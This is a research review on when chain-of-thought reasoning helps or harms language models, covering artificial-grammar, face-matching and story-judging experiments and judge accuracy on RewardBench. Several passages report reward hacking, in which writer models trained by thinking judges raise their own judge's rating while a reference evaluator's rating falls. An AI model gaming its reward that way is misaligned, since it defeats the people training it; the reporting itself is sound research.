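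Those who deliberated took an average of 9.2 seconds per choice, and the others took 5.6. Forst and Glöckner used each person's choices, response times and confidence to infer which strategy best described that person. The candidates included following the best expert, counting the favourable ratings, adding up the ratings weighted by each expert's record, and a network model that weighs all the evidence at once. The network model best described 59% of people, and the mix of strategies did not differ reliably between the two groups.

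Deliberation did make the choices somewhat better. They agreed with the statistically correct answer 91% of the time, against 87% for the intuitive group. People may have used the extra time for checking, or for weighing the experts' records more accurately. The sample may also have been too small to detect a modest change in strategy. Forst and Glöckner avoided making people think aloud because this might have disturbed the process they wanted to study. Their result is about taking more time, so it does not contradict the harm that comes from putting reasons into words.

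### Three tasks where reasoning also hurt models

A chain of thought is made of words, so research on people suggests where it might do harm. To test this, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, chose six kinds of task in which verbal thinking makes people perform worse. They adapted one well-known experiment of each kind and ran each experiment on models with and without a chain of thought. (This team, led by Ryan Liu, is not the Liu and colleagues who trained the reward models described earlier.)

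In the first experiment, the models had to recognise letter strings from an artificial grammar. The grammar is like a map of one-way streets with a letter on each street, and any route from start to finish spells a valid string. People who see enough valid strings can often recognise new ones without being able to state the rules, and they tend to do worse if they try to put their knowledge into words.

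Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars. For each one, a model saw 15 valid strings and then had to classify 44 new ones, which makes 4,400 problems. Half of the new strings were valid. The others were valid strings with one letter changed so that they broke the rules. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
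| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% |

GPT-4o lost 23 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed. With a chain of thought, every model scored between 51% and 68%, however well it had done without one. This resembles Dijkstra's scheme, in which explaining hurts people who judge well but cannot say how. GPT-4o could classify the strings well, but its written reasoning did not capture how it did so. The weaker models had little skill to lose, which is partly arithmetic, since a score already near 50% cannot fall much further.

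In one example, GPT-4o wrote that all the valid strings had seven letters, although nine of the 15 it was given were shorter. It then accepted each letter of a new six-letter string but wrongly rejected the string for being too short. Without the written analysis, it would not have had this false length rule to apply.

Other ways of reasoning did not solve the problem. Telling GPT-4o to look for pairs of adjacent letters, a sensible approach to this kind of grammar, raised its accuracy only to 68.4%. On a subset of 440 problems, having it write five separate lines of reasoning and vote for the best gave 64.6%, compared with 62.5% for an ordinary chain of thought and 94.0% for an immediate answer. Reasoning also lowered accuracy on simpler grammars, until they became so easy that GPT-4o got everything right with or without it.

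The second experiment used 500 face-matching problems. Each showed a computer-generated face and five candidates, one of which was another picture of the same person. All the faces in a problem had the same race, gender, age group, eye colour and type of hair, so a simple description could not tell them apart. The models could see all the pictures when they answered, so the task did not test memory.

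All six models did worse with a chain of thought, although for one of them the drop was small enough to be chance. GPT-4o fell from 64% to 51%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 66% to 55%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 98% to 95%. Two open models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, both with and without a chain of thought, because weaker models often answered that all the pictures showed the same person. The results for these two models are not very informative.

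The team also tried 100 problems in which the candidates did not share a description. Words should be more useful here, because "an old man with grey hair" might be enough to rule out the others. Yet GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 32%, a larger drop than before. This is further evidence that reasoning hurts on such tasks, as Liu and colleagues say, but it fits poorly with the idea that reasoning hurts because words cannot distinguish the faces. The model may have failed in some simpler way, such as by describing the pictures wrongly.

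The third experiment used a rule with exceptions. A model had to learn to sort ten vehicles into two classes. One feature predicted the right class for eight of them. For example, vehicles suited to cold climates might mostly be in class A. Each vehicle also had its own licence plate, so a model could get all ten right by memorizing each plate's class. The model went through the list up to 15 times and learned after each guess whether it was correct. Its earlier guesses and the correct answers stayed in the prompt.

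GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to get the whole list right without reasoning, but 12.5 with a chain of thought, and with a chain of thought it often never succeeded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3 passes to 6.4, and Claude 3 Opus from 2.4 to 5.5. Reasoning helped GPT-4o on the first pass, when it had not yet seen the vehicles and a general rule was the best available guide. After that, GPT-4o with reasoning stayed at about eight correct out of ten, the score it would get by following the rule and ignoring the exceptions.

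Williams and colleagues (2013), whose experiment Liu's team adapted, found that people who try to explain the classes make a similar mistake. For the models, however, better instructions removed the harm. GPT-4o got every list right on the second pass, with or without a chain of thought, when the prompt told it to ignore the other features and check whether it had already seen the same licence plate. The problem was what the model reasoned about by default. The person writing the prompt could change that, but this person already knew which feature mattered.

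### Three tasks where the human harm did not reappear

In one of the remaining tasks, people judge whether two statements contradict each other. For example, "if it rains, the match is always cancelled" contradicts "it rained, but the match was not cancelled". People who first explain how both statements could be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. Reasoning made some models much more accurate. On problems built from two existing collections of sentences, GPT-4o rose from little better than guessing to about 94%, and Llama 3.1 70B gained more than 25 points. Asking models to explain the inconsistency gave much the same results as simply asking them to reason first.

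Liu and colleagues suggest that models have seen a lot of formal logic in training, whereas the people in the original experiment had no expertise in logic. This could explain GPT-4o's gain, but not why Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which presumably had similar training material, lost four to eight points on the same problems.

Another task was to choose how much water to put in an empty cup so that, when tilted, it would start to spill at the same angle as a partly full cup of a different shape. People do better if they imagine tilting the cups than if they reason in words. Models have no bodily experience, so reasoning in words should not displace anything useful. Reasoning did not significantly change the accuracy of any of the five models, but there were only 100 problems, and the models chose the right one of four marks just 31% to 42% of the time. A test this small could easily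 miss a drop of five or even ten percentage points.

The last task came from Dijksterhuis's research. His participants saw each of 48 statements about four apartments for four seconds, and those who then deliberated chose worse than those who did a distracting task. The models received 320 statements, which stayed in the prompt while they reasoned. A chain of thought improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices by 10 to 14 points. Claude 3 Opus also improved, but GPT-4o gained only when the best apartment was clearly ahead. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with it, mainly because it often failed to give an answer after reasoning. In their written reasoning, models roughly added up the importance of each feature, which a person cannot do with dozens of half-remembered facts.

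### When a human effect should carry over

Liu and colleagues use these results to propose a test for whether a human effect will carry over to language models. The test is to ask why verbal thinking hurts people at a task, and then whether models have the same limitation.

| Task | Why words are thought to hurt people | Effect of a chain of thought on models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammars | People recognise patterns they cannot state | Seven of eight models less accurate |
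| Matching faces | Words capture fine visual detail badly | All six less accurate, one not significantly |
| Rule with exceptions | Explaining favours simple, general rules | All three slower to learn |
| Contradictory statements | People lack training in logic | Mixed, with some very large gains |
| Tilting cups | Imagined movement works better than words | No reliable change |
| Choosing an apartment | Working memory is too small | Mostly better, except where a model gave no answer |

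Thinking in words should also hurt language models when the harm to people comes from the limits of language or from relying on over-general rules, because models reason in language too. Harm from a small working memory, a lack of logical training or the loss of bodily simulation should not carry over. Looking at the cause of the harm is a sensible way to use the human research, and more precise than asking whether a task is "intuitive".

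The evidence for the second half of the test is weaker. The harm to people in the apartment task may be an artefact of forcing them to deliberate, as Payne and colleagues' experiment suggests. If so, there was no harm to carry over to models, and their better memory doesn't explain its absence. The cup experiment was small, and the results on contradictions varied from model to model. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have removed the harm when they adapted the tasks. For example, a model that had to rely on a limited memory of the apartments might deliberate as badly as people supposedly do.

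The team tested whether tasks picked at random would have given similar results. It compared its 50 differences between reasoning and immediate answers with 378 such differences from a review by Sprague and colleagues, who had found that chains of thought help mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. In 100,000 random samples of 50 from the review, none had as large an average drop. Human research therefore seems to be a good guide to where reasoning may hurt models. But this comparison overstates the certainty, because the 50 differences come from only six kinds of task and are far from independent.

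Applied to grading, the test suggests that over-general rules are a more likely danger than a small working memory, because a judge usually has the whole answer in its prompt. For example, the rule "a well-organised answer is a better answer" usually holds, but a judge that writes it down may then favour a well-organised answer that is wrong. This is a prediction, since none of the six tasks involved grading.

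### The comparison with o1-preview, and newer models

The largest drop Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points, comes from comparing two different models. They could not stop OpenAI's o1-preview from reasoning before it answered, so they compared it with GPT-4o answering immediately. On 440 of the grammar problems, o1-preview scored 57.7% and GPT-4o scored 94.0%. The models also differ in their training, so the gap does not measure the effect of reasoning alone.

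GPT-4o's results suggest that reasoning could account for most of the gap between its immediate answers and o1-preview's. On a set of 440 problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when it answered immediately and 62.5% with a chain of thought, a drop of 31.5 points with no change of model. The remaining five points might come from o1-preview's longer reasoning or from some other difference between the two models.

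All of these models date from 2024, and all except o1-preview reasoned only because the prompt told them to. The grammar and face experiments also limited the written reasoning to 1,000 tokens. A newer model with a higher limit might reconstruct a grammar correctly and do better by reasoning than by answering immediately. The drop for GPT-4o is therefore good evidence that a chain of thought can damage a skill a model already has, but it is a poor estimate of how often this happens in current models.

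The experiments on newer models by Boppana and colleagues, described earlier, bear on this only indirectly, since they show that reasoning can be wasteful without being harmful. A more direct test would run Liu's six published tasks on a current model with reasoning switched on and off, as Jayarao and colleagues did for grading. The grammar task would be especially informative, because a model that reasons well enough to work out the rules should no longer do worse when it writes them down.

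## Model judges of short stories, with and without reasoning

Of the tasks language models do, choosing the better of two short stories is the most like rating jams. The choice is a matter of taste, and researchers usually check it against what a crowd of readers preferred. If writing out reasons distorts a model's taste the way it seems to distort people's, models that reason before judging should agree with readers less often than models that only give an answer.

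### Reddit votes as a criterion

Much of the evidence comes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas, other users write the stories, and readers vote for the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs stories written for the same prompt and treats the one with more votes as the better one.

Because earlier stories have longer to collect votes, Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the winner had appeared after the loser. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A small model trained on pairs selected without the timing rule plateaued at about 65% agreement with the final test set. One trained on pairs selected without the length balancing plateaued at 70% and strongly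 favored longer stories.

This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards. The team trained answer-only judges and thinking judges, which read both stories together, and score-only models, which read one story at a time and output a number. The story with the higher number wins.

The best score-only model agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs, and the best answer-only judge did almost as well. Adding a chain of thought lowered agreement to 72%, or 74% at the largest size. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%.

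The drop looks like the jam result, but the thinking judges also had different training. They learned to imitate rationales written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes only 70% of the time when it judged the stories itself. They may well have learned this less accurate judge's mistakes along with its reasoning.

### Results that seem to favour reasoning

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Its test, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs of model-written texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres from poetry to product manuals. After a filter removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors, trained annotators scored the rest for creativity and style. Models that gave only a score picked the text annotators rated higher in 52.7% of pairs on average, barely better than guessing, while reward models that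 wrote out their reasoning reached 81.8%.

The 29-point gap compares an average with a single best result, the 81.8% that RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored on the English pairs. The other two reasoning models scored between 50% and 63%, and all three average about 65% across the two languages, which reduces the gap to 12 points. Another reasoning model of the same size and series, built on a different base model, scored 56.8% in English, a 25-point difference that reasoning cannot explain because both models reason.

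The score-only average is not very reliable either. Two of the four models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error, and one of them was built to grade mathematics. The LitBench result shows that score-only models can judge stories much better than this when they are trained on stories.

Ying and colleagues also tested 14 general-purpose models without special training and found almost no correlation between reasoning and accuracy (0.08). This is weak evidence, because they counted DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, as a standard model.

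A judge in *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) agreed with the LitBench labels 80.7% of the time, more than any of Fein and colleagues' judges. Wei, Zhu and colleagues credit its "generative reasoning", but the judge writes no reasoning about the stories. It is prompted to compare them internally and output only the winner.

The judge does use a list of five criteria, which a separate model writes after seeing the prompt but neither story. For a wedding blessing, the list included emotional resonance and conciseness. Because the criteria are written before the stories are seen, they cannot be excuses for liking one of them, and they may be useful. But Wei and colleagues did not test the judge without the criteria, and it also had a newer base model and extra training data, so it is unclear whether the criteria helped. Their appendix describes the standard for scoring the judge as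 the verdicts of commercial models, although the baseline figures match those that Fein and colleagues obtained from the votes.

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for reasoning. On 500 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters, its thinking judge was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a score-only model with the same base. Li and colleagues first trained the thinking judge to imitate reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only cases where Gemini's verdict matched the screenwriters' with the stories in either order. They then trained it on other pairs, rewarding each correct verdict. Imitation alone brought it to 63.1%, so some of its advantage comes from the training method. They did not train an answer-only judge to compare two stories directly, which would be needed to isolate the effect of reasoning.

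*How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) comes closest to a fair test, though it tested pictures instead of stories. The same models rated the creativity of sketches and AI-generated images with and without reasoning. Reasoning did not meaningfully improve their agreement with human ratings.

### More accurate judges, lower-rated writers

All these studies check judges against fixed sets of examples. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) also used story judges to train other models to write.

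The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 LitBench pairs. This reference evaluator gives verdicts without reasoning, and it agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, which the researchers used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned directly from the labels. The thinking judges wrote their own reasoning, without examples to imitate, and received a reward when their verdict matched the label.

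The thinking judges agreed with the reference evaluator more often at every size. This differs from the LitBench result, probably because of the training method. Raychev and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge reached 60.0% with no training, 64.7% when taught to imitate a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% when rewarded for correct verdicts. Fein and colleagues had used imitation, so their six-point drop may be due more to a poor way of teaching a judge to reason than to reasoning itself.

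The team then used each judge to train a writer. The writer produced two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and the training made the writer more likely to produce stories like the one picked. This continued with new stories for about 460 steps. The reference evaluator compared stories from different stages of every run, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A writer rated *d* points above another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons.

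The gaps below compare the highest rating each writer reached. The last column applies the Elo formula to them.

| Writer size (parameters) | Judge size (parameters) | Lead of the answer-only judge's writer (Elo) | 95% interval | Expected wins for that writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
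| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

Training with the answer-only judge produced the higher-rated writer in seven of the eight settings, and five of the intervals for the gap in ratings lie wholly above zero. The intervals account for chance in the comparisons between stories but not in the training. The study has only one training run for each judge in each setting, so a second run could change the gaps by more than the intervals suggest.

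Ratings of writers trained by thinking judges also fell further after their peak, by 130 points on average compared with 60 for writers trained by non-thinking judges. In one run, a writer's rating from its own thinking judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its rating from the reference evaluator fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings are on separate scales, but their movement in opposite directions is typical of reward hacking.

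A similar thing happened with two versions of the same thinking judge. The version from 250 training steps agreed with the reference evaluator 79.2% of the time and the version from 300 steps agreed 82.3% of the time, but the earlier version trained the better writer.

### How accuracy and training value come apart

A fixed test set contains stories people happened to write, but during training the judge evaluates stories from a writer that is adapting to it.

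Suppose a thinking judge is usually accurate but overrates stories that end by spelling out a moral, and that pairs in which only the worse story has a moral make up 5% of the test set. During training, the writer learns that stories with morals win, and such pairs later make up half of all pairs.

| | Thinking judge correct | Answer-only judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 88% | 80% |
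| Pairs where only the worse story has a moral | 20% | 75% |
| Test set, with 5% such pairs | 85% | 80% |
| Late in training, with 50% such pairs | 54% | 78% |

The judge that reasons before answering does better on the test set, but by the end its accuracy is barely above chance. The judge that gives only an answer would still be right about most of the same pairs.

Real judges' accuracy varies this much with the kind of story. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that a widely used method of scoring stories was 94% accurate on pairs in which a model had written both stories, but 54% accurate when a person had written one of them. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a group of model judges was tuned to match human ratings of existing stories, then compared pairs of new stories, one from a model that reasons before writing and one from a model that does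 not. The judges preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while people gave it 55.2% of their votes.

Fein and colleagues' score-only model agreed with Reddit votes 78% of the time but did less well on new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Crowd workers chose the story it ranked best for a prompt 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, predicted its value in training much less well than its accuracy on examples from the training prompts did. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that benchmark scores predict how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers. In training, it also mattered whether the reward model and the model being trained came from the same family. Ordinary accuracy may be more informative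 for picking among finished answers because the model that wrote them has no chance to adapt to the judge.

Mistakes can also differ in how much they affect the writer. Suppose the reference evaluator prefers story 1 to story 2. Let Δ be how much training has increased the writer's log-probability of story 1 relative to that of story 2. Training minimises −log σ(βΔ) if the judge picks story 1 and −log σ(−βΔ) if it picks story 2, where β is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

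Each training step follows the gradient of one of these expressions, the direction in which it changes fastest. The two gradients differ by β∇Δ, so a wrong verdict shifts the update by that amount. The size and direction of ∇Δ depend on the pair, so two judges that make the same number of mistakes can produce very different writers if their mistakes fall on different pairs.

The judge also affects which pairs the writer learns from. Raychev and colleagues showed each pair to the judge in both orders and discarded it if the two verdicts cancelled out. A judge that is inconsistent on some kind of story would therefore give the writer little feedback about it. Raychev and colleagues suggest that this filtering and the unequal effects of mistakes may explain their result, but they did not measure how much either contributed.

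### How far to trust the reversal

Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the difference in their writers could come from either the reasoning or the training method.

A bigger problem is that the reference evaluator may share preferences with the answer-only judges that human readers do not have, because it is also an answer-only model and comes from the same Qwen3 family. Raychev and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar stories a judge may increasingly revert to the preferences of the model it was fine-tuned from.

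Another model, Qwen3-235B, compared the writers' best stories in two of the eight settings. It preferred the answer-only judge's writer in 17 of 40 comparisons when the judges had 4 billion parameters and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The total, 42 of 80, is too close to half to show which writers are better. But the Elo gaps imply that the total would have been about 60 if Qwen3-235B had shared the reference evaluator's preferences. Much of the answer-only advantage therefore seems to depend on the evaluator, although Qwen3-235B also had a different grading prompt.

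A high rating did not guarantee varied writing, either. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best writer had the same opening line. A judge that is shown only two stories at a time cannot detect that hundreds of others begin the same way.

In the reward-hacking experiment by Liu and colleagues, where thinking judges had the advantage, the gold-standard evaluator reasoned at length before scoring. So in both studies, the judges that worked the same way as the reference evaluator did better. Both studies also found that thinking judges trained by rewards alone can lead to reward hacking. Liu and colleagues gave answer-only judges a rubric written by the gold-standard evaluator, but this did not produce the same benefit as reasoning.

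Human readers are a better test than another model. Li and colleagues asked people to compare stories from two writer models, one trained with their thinking judge and one with the score-only model. People preferred the story from the writer trained with the thinking judge 62.7% of the time. This is good evidence that a thinking judge can be useful in training, but the score-only model was so inaccurate that it was easy to beat.

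### Do reasons change what a judge gives weight to?

According to the attribute-weighting account of the jam and poster studies, writing reasons gives more weight to whatever is easy to describe. This could also explain the LitBench drop. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that popular stories often had an unexpected twist or a clever joke, while unpopular ones were not typically ungrammatical or incoherent. An inconsistency may be easier to describe than why a joke works, so a judge that has to give reasons may give it more weight.

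There is little direct support for this. Verdicts were more often correct when the explanation discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations were only weakly related to accuracy. In *How LLMs See Creativity*, a model given only the written reasoning could closely reconstruct the original ratings (a correlation of 0.82). The poster study found a similarly close match between reasons and ratings, but a judge that chose its rating first and wrote its reasons afterwards would produce the same match.

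The account predicts that thinking judges will agree less with the criterion on fixed pairs, but in Raychev and colleagues' results they agreed more. One could extend it by supposing that features that are easy to describe are also easy for a writer to produce, which would make thinking judges easier to exploit. Nobody has tested this on story judges, so the resemblance to the human studies is only suggestive.

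Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, provide a way to test this. They had 21 model judges compare pairs of answers overall and, separately, on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. For each judge, they fitted the equation P(A wins) = σ(*b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₈₇*d*₈₇). Each *d* records which answer the judge rated higher on an attribute, each *w* is the weight of that attribute in the judge's overall choices, and *b* is a constant. Even when judges chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons included in the analysis. The weights differed between judges, but each judge's weights were stable across different halves of the data.

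Cao and colleagues did not compare judges with and without reasoning. The LitBench pairs could be used for this, by fitting one set of weights to a judge's immediate verdicts, another to its verdicts after reasoning, and a third to the readers' votes. If the weighting account is right, how the judge compares two stories on each attribute should stay much the same after reasoning, but its weights should shift towards the attributes mentioned in its reasoning. Where accuracy falls, the weights should also move away from those that fit the votes. If the comparisons on each attribute changed, reasoning would be affecting what the judge detects in the stories.

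The test would need to compare the relative sizes of the weights, because a judge that is just more erratic has smaller weights on everything. Measuring accuracy instead of the weights would not be enough. When Cao and colleagues gave one small model a rubric, its accuracy rose while its weights moved further from those that best fitted the correct labels.

Fitted weights describe a judge's choices but not the computation behind them, so a change in the weights would not prove that the written reasons caused it. An experimenter could test this by randomly telling the judge to write about either the plot or the prose, then checking whether the weight on that attribute rises. To find out whether a writing model learns to exploit the weights of a judge that reasons, the experimenter could repeat the measurements on stories from early and late in the model's training, and have human readers choose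 between the same stories.

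## Model judges with reasoning switched on and off: accuracy, bias and spread of scores

The thinking and answer-only story judges usually differed in their training too. Jayarao and colleagues avoided this problem by switching reasoning on and off in three small Qwen 3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters). They used RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs of answers in which people have verified the better one. The pairs cover ordinary chat, hard chat (where the two answers are difficult to tell apart), safety, and a category called reasoning (mathematics and code).

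The 4-billion-parameter model gave these results. The consistency figures come from swapping the order of the two answers.

| | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | Consistency, no reasoning | Consistency, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | 76.4% | 96.4% |
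| Average | 79.1% | 89.7% | 83.4% | 91.3% |

About nine-tenths of the gain in accuracy comes from hard chat, mathematics and code. Reasoning has the most to offer where a judge can check a solution line by line in writing. On hard chat, reasoning changed 22.5% of the verdicts from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. On ordinary chat the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, but the immediate verdicts there were already 95% right, which left little room for improvement. RewardBench also leaves out most questions of pure taste, because its pairs need a clear winner.

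The pattern was similar in 23 other languages, where the same model's average accuracy rose from 75.6% to 84.5% and its accuracy on ordinary chat did not change.

Reasoning helped less when the judge lacked the necessary ability. The smallest model improved by 19 points on ordinary chat and on mathematics and code, but stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety. It may have done no worse than guessing on those two, though Jayarao and colleagues say it did. The model gave no usable verdict in 7% of its hard-chat replies and 4% of its safety replies. If those replies were scored as errors, the remaining verdicts were right about half the time.

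A written rubric improved safety verdicts more than reasoning did. The 4-billion-parameter model was right 95.3% of the time with a rubric and no reasoning, compared with 87.7% with reasoning and no rubric. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, reasoning made almost no difference to safety verdicts (71.6% against 71.7%), while a rubric raised accuracy to 84.5%. The rubrics described a correct refusal and warned against refusing harmless requests. These are matters of policy, which a judge cannot work out by reasoning if it has not been told them. Rubrics added only 1.5 points on mathematics and code, where the judge's difficulty was finding the error. The published results do not include a judge with both a rubric and reasoning, so it is unclear whether combining them would improve accuracy further.

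### Is the judge less biased or just less erratic?

Consistency was also higher with reasoning under other irrelevant changes. When another model padded the worse answer with extra words, the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict 83.5% of the time with reasoning and 73.9% without. When the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, it kept its verdict 91.8% of the time with reasoning and 86.6% without.

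Jayarao and colleagues report that reasoning raised consistency on hard chat by 5 to 12 points for every kind of bias, but their own results include a fall, from 85.7% to 83.7%, when the prompt named an author such as ChatGPT or a human expert. The fall may well be due to chance. If the 1,000 items in the bias tests match the benchmark's proportions, only about 150 are hard chat, and two points is about three verdicts.

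A rise in consistency could mean that the judge has become less random, with its biases unchanged. But randomness seems to explain few of the model's mistakes. Taking the majority of three verdicts from the model without reasoning raised accuracy by less than two points in every category. If its mistakes on mathematics and code had been independent, this would have raised accuracy from 77% to about 87%. Accuracy rose only to 77.8%, so the model was mostly repeating the same mistakes.

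Feng and colleagues tested randomness more directly by running one judge 20 times on each of 800 pairs of answers, using the same prompt each time. They conclude that a single verdict matches the judge's usual verdict on that pair at least 97% of the time. Two runs of the same prompt would disagree about 6% of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03). When the two answers swapped places, the thirteen judges in their main test gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 57% of the hard pairs. That much randomness cannot explain most of the inconsistency, although other judges may be more erratic than the one they ran repeatedly.

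Reasoning can make a judge's verdicts depend less on the order of the answers without weakening its bias toward the first one. Suppose a judge adds one point to whichever answer comes first. If the better answer leads by half a point, swapping the order reverses the verdict. If the judge then reasons and finds a fatal error in the worse answer, the lead may grow to five points, and swapping the order no longer changes the verdict. But the judge is still adding a point for first place, and that point will decide the result when two answers are equally good.

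The results by category fit this explanation. Consistency under swapped order rose by 20 points on mathematics and code, where reasoning can uncover a decisive error, but did not change on ordinary chat.

Accuracy and consistency together also show how often the judge was wrong in both orders. If *x* is the share of pairs it gets right in both orders, *y* the share it gets wrong in both, and *z* the share where its verdict depends on order, then accuracy is *x* + *z*/2 and consistency is 1 − *z*, so *y* = 1 − accuracy − *z*/2. On hard chat, *y* was about 26% without reasoning and 11% with it, though both figures are approximate because the consistency figures come from a smaller sample. Averaging the two orders would not have corrected any of these errors. Reasoning clearly made this judge better at telling which answer was right, and some of the gain in consistency probably came from that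 improvement.

### Reading the whole spread of scores

When a model judge is about to write a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including each number on the scale. Most testers record only the number the model writes, which doesn't show how strongly the model favoured it. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares this practice with averaging all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

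The following invented example shows why it matters.

| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Most likely score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |

The most likely score is 4 for both answers, so a tester who records only that score sees a tie, even though A has a higher average. Drawing one score at random for each answer would be a poor substitute for comparing averages, since A would win 45% of the time, B would win 13% and the rest would be ties.

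When Llama 3.1 8B scored answers without reasoning, its most likely scores for the two answers tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs. On 69% of those tied pairs, the average score was higher for the better answer. A tie earns half a point in this test, so using the average to break ties should add about 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or nearly 7 points of accuracy. The actual gain was 7.1 points, from 72.2% to 79.3%.

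Wang and colleagues then tested how a chain of thought changes these probabilities. Their judges, GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, gave verdicts both immediately and after writing a short explanation. Writing an explanation first concentrated more of the probability on one score. On a scale of 1 to 9, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for a single answer averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 points with one.

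When judges gave scores and the tester used the average, omitting the explanation improved accuracy in 15 of 20 comparisons where judges scored one answer at a time, and in 15 of another 20 where they scored both answers in the same prompt. But when judges had to pick the better of two answers, the smaller models did better with an explanation. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, using the judges' probabilities throughout.

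| Judge | Scoring each answer separately: with / without explanation | Picking the better answer: with / without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% / 88.0% | 88.6% / 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% / 79.3% | 74.2% / 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8% / 72.1% | 63.9% / 59.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6% / 75.2% | 69.7% / 48.8% |

These results are consistent with those for Qwen 3. Both studies find that small models benefit from reasoning when they pick the better of two answers. The drop for Prometheus probably overstates the benefit. On a second benchmark, MT-Bench, it was right only 33% of the time without an explanation, while guessing would give 50%, so something about the prompt seems to have caused extra errors.

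The advantage of omitting the explanation also depends on using the probabilities the model assigns to each possible score. In the separate-scoring format, omitting it raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points when the tester used the probability-weighted average score, but by only 1.4 points with the most likely score. GPT-4o did slightly better with explanations when the tester used the most likely score.

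### Why one chain of thought loses information

A judge could write many different chains of thought about the same answer, and they might lead to different scores. If *s* is the score and *r* is the chain it happens to write, the variance of the score across all possible chains has two parts:

Var(*s*) = E[Var(*s* | *r*)] + Var(E[*s* | *r*])

When a model judge reasons before scoring, it can still be uncertain about the score after writing a particular chain of reasoning, and its score can also vary from one chain to another. The probabilities of the score tokens after a single chain reflect only the first kind of uncertainty, so the judge may give a 4 nearly all the probability when a different chain would have led it to give a 5 just as much.

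A tester could recover the lost part by having the judge write several chains of reasoning and averaging the resulting scores. Wang and colleagues used one chain per verdict and acknowledge that they did not try this. They also tried only one explanation prompt for each format, with models not trained to reason at length. Their result is therefore a good reason not to rely on one short explanation per score, but a weaker reason to avoid reasoning altogether.

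The loss of spread only partly resembles what happened to the students who rated every piece of information about their courses. Those students became more moderate, and their opinions of different courses moved closer together. A model that writes an explanation becomes more committed, and its possible scores for a single answer move closer together, but the gap between its scores for two answers need not shrink.

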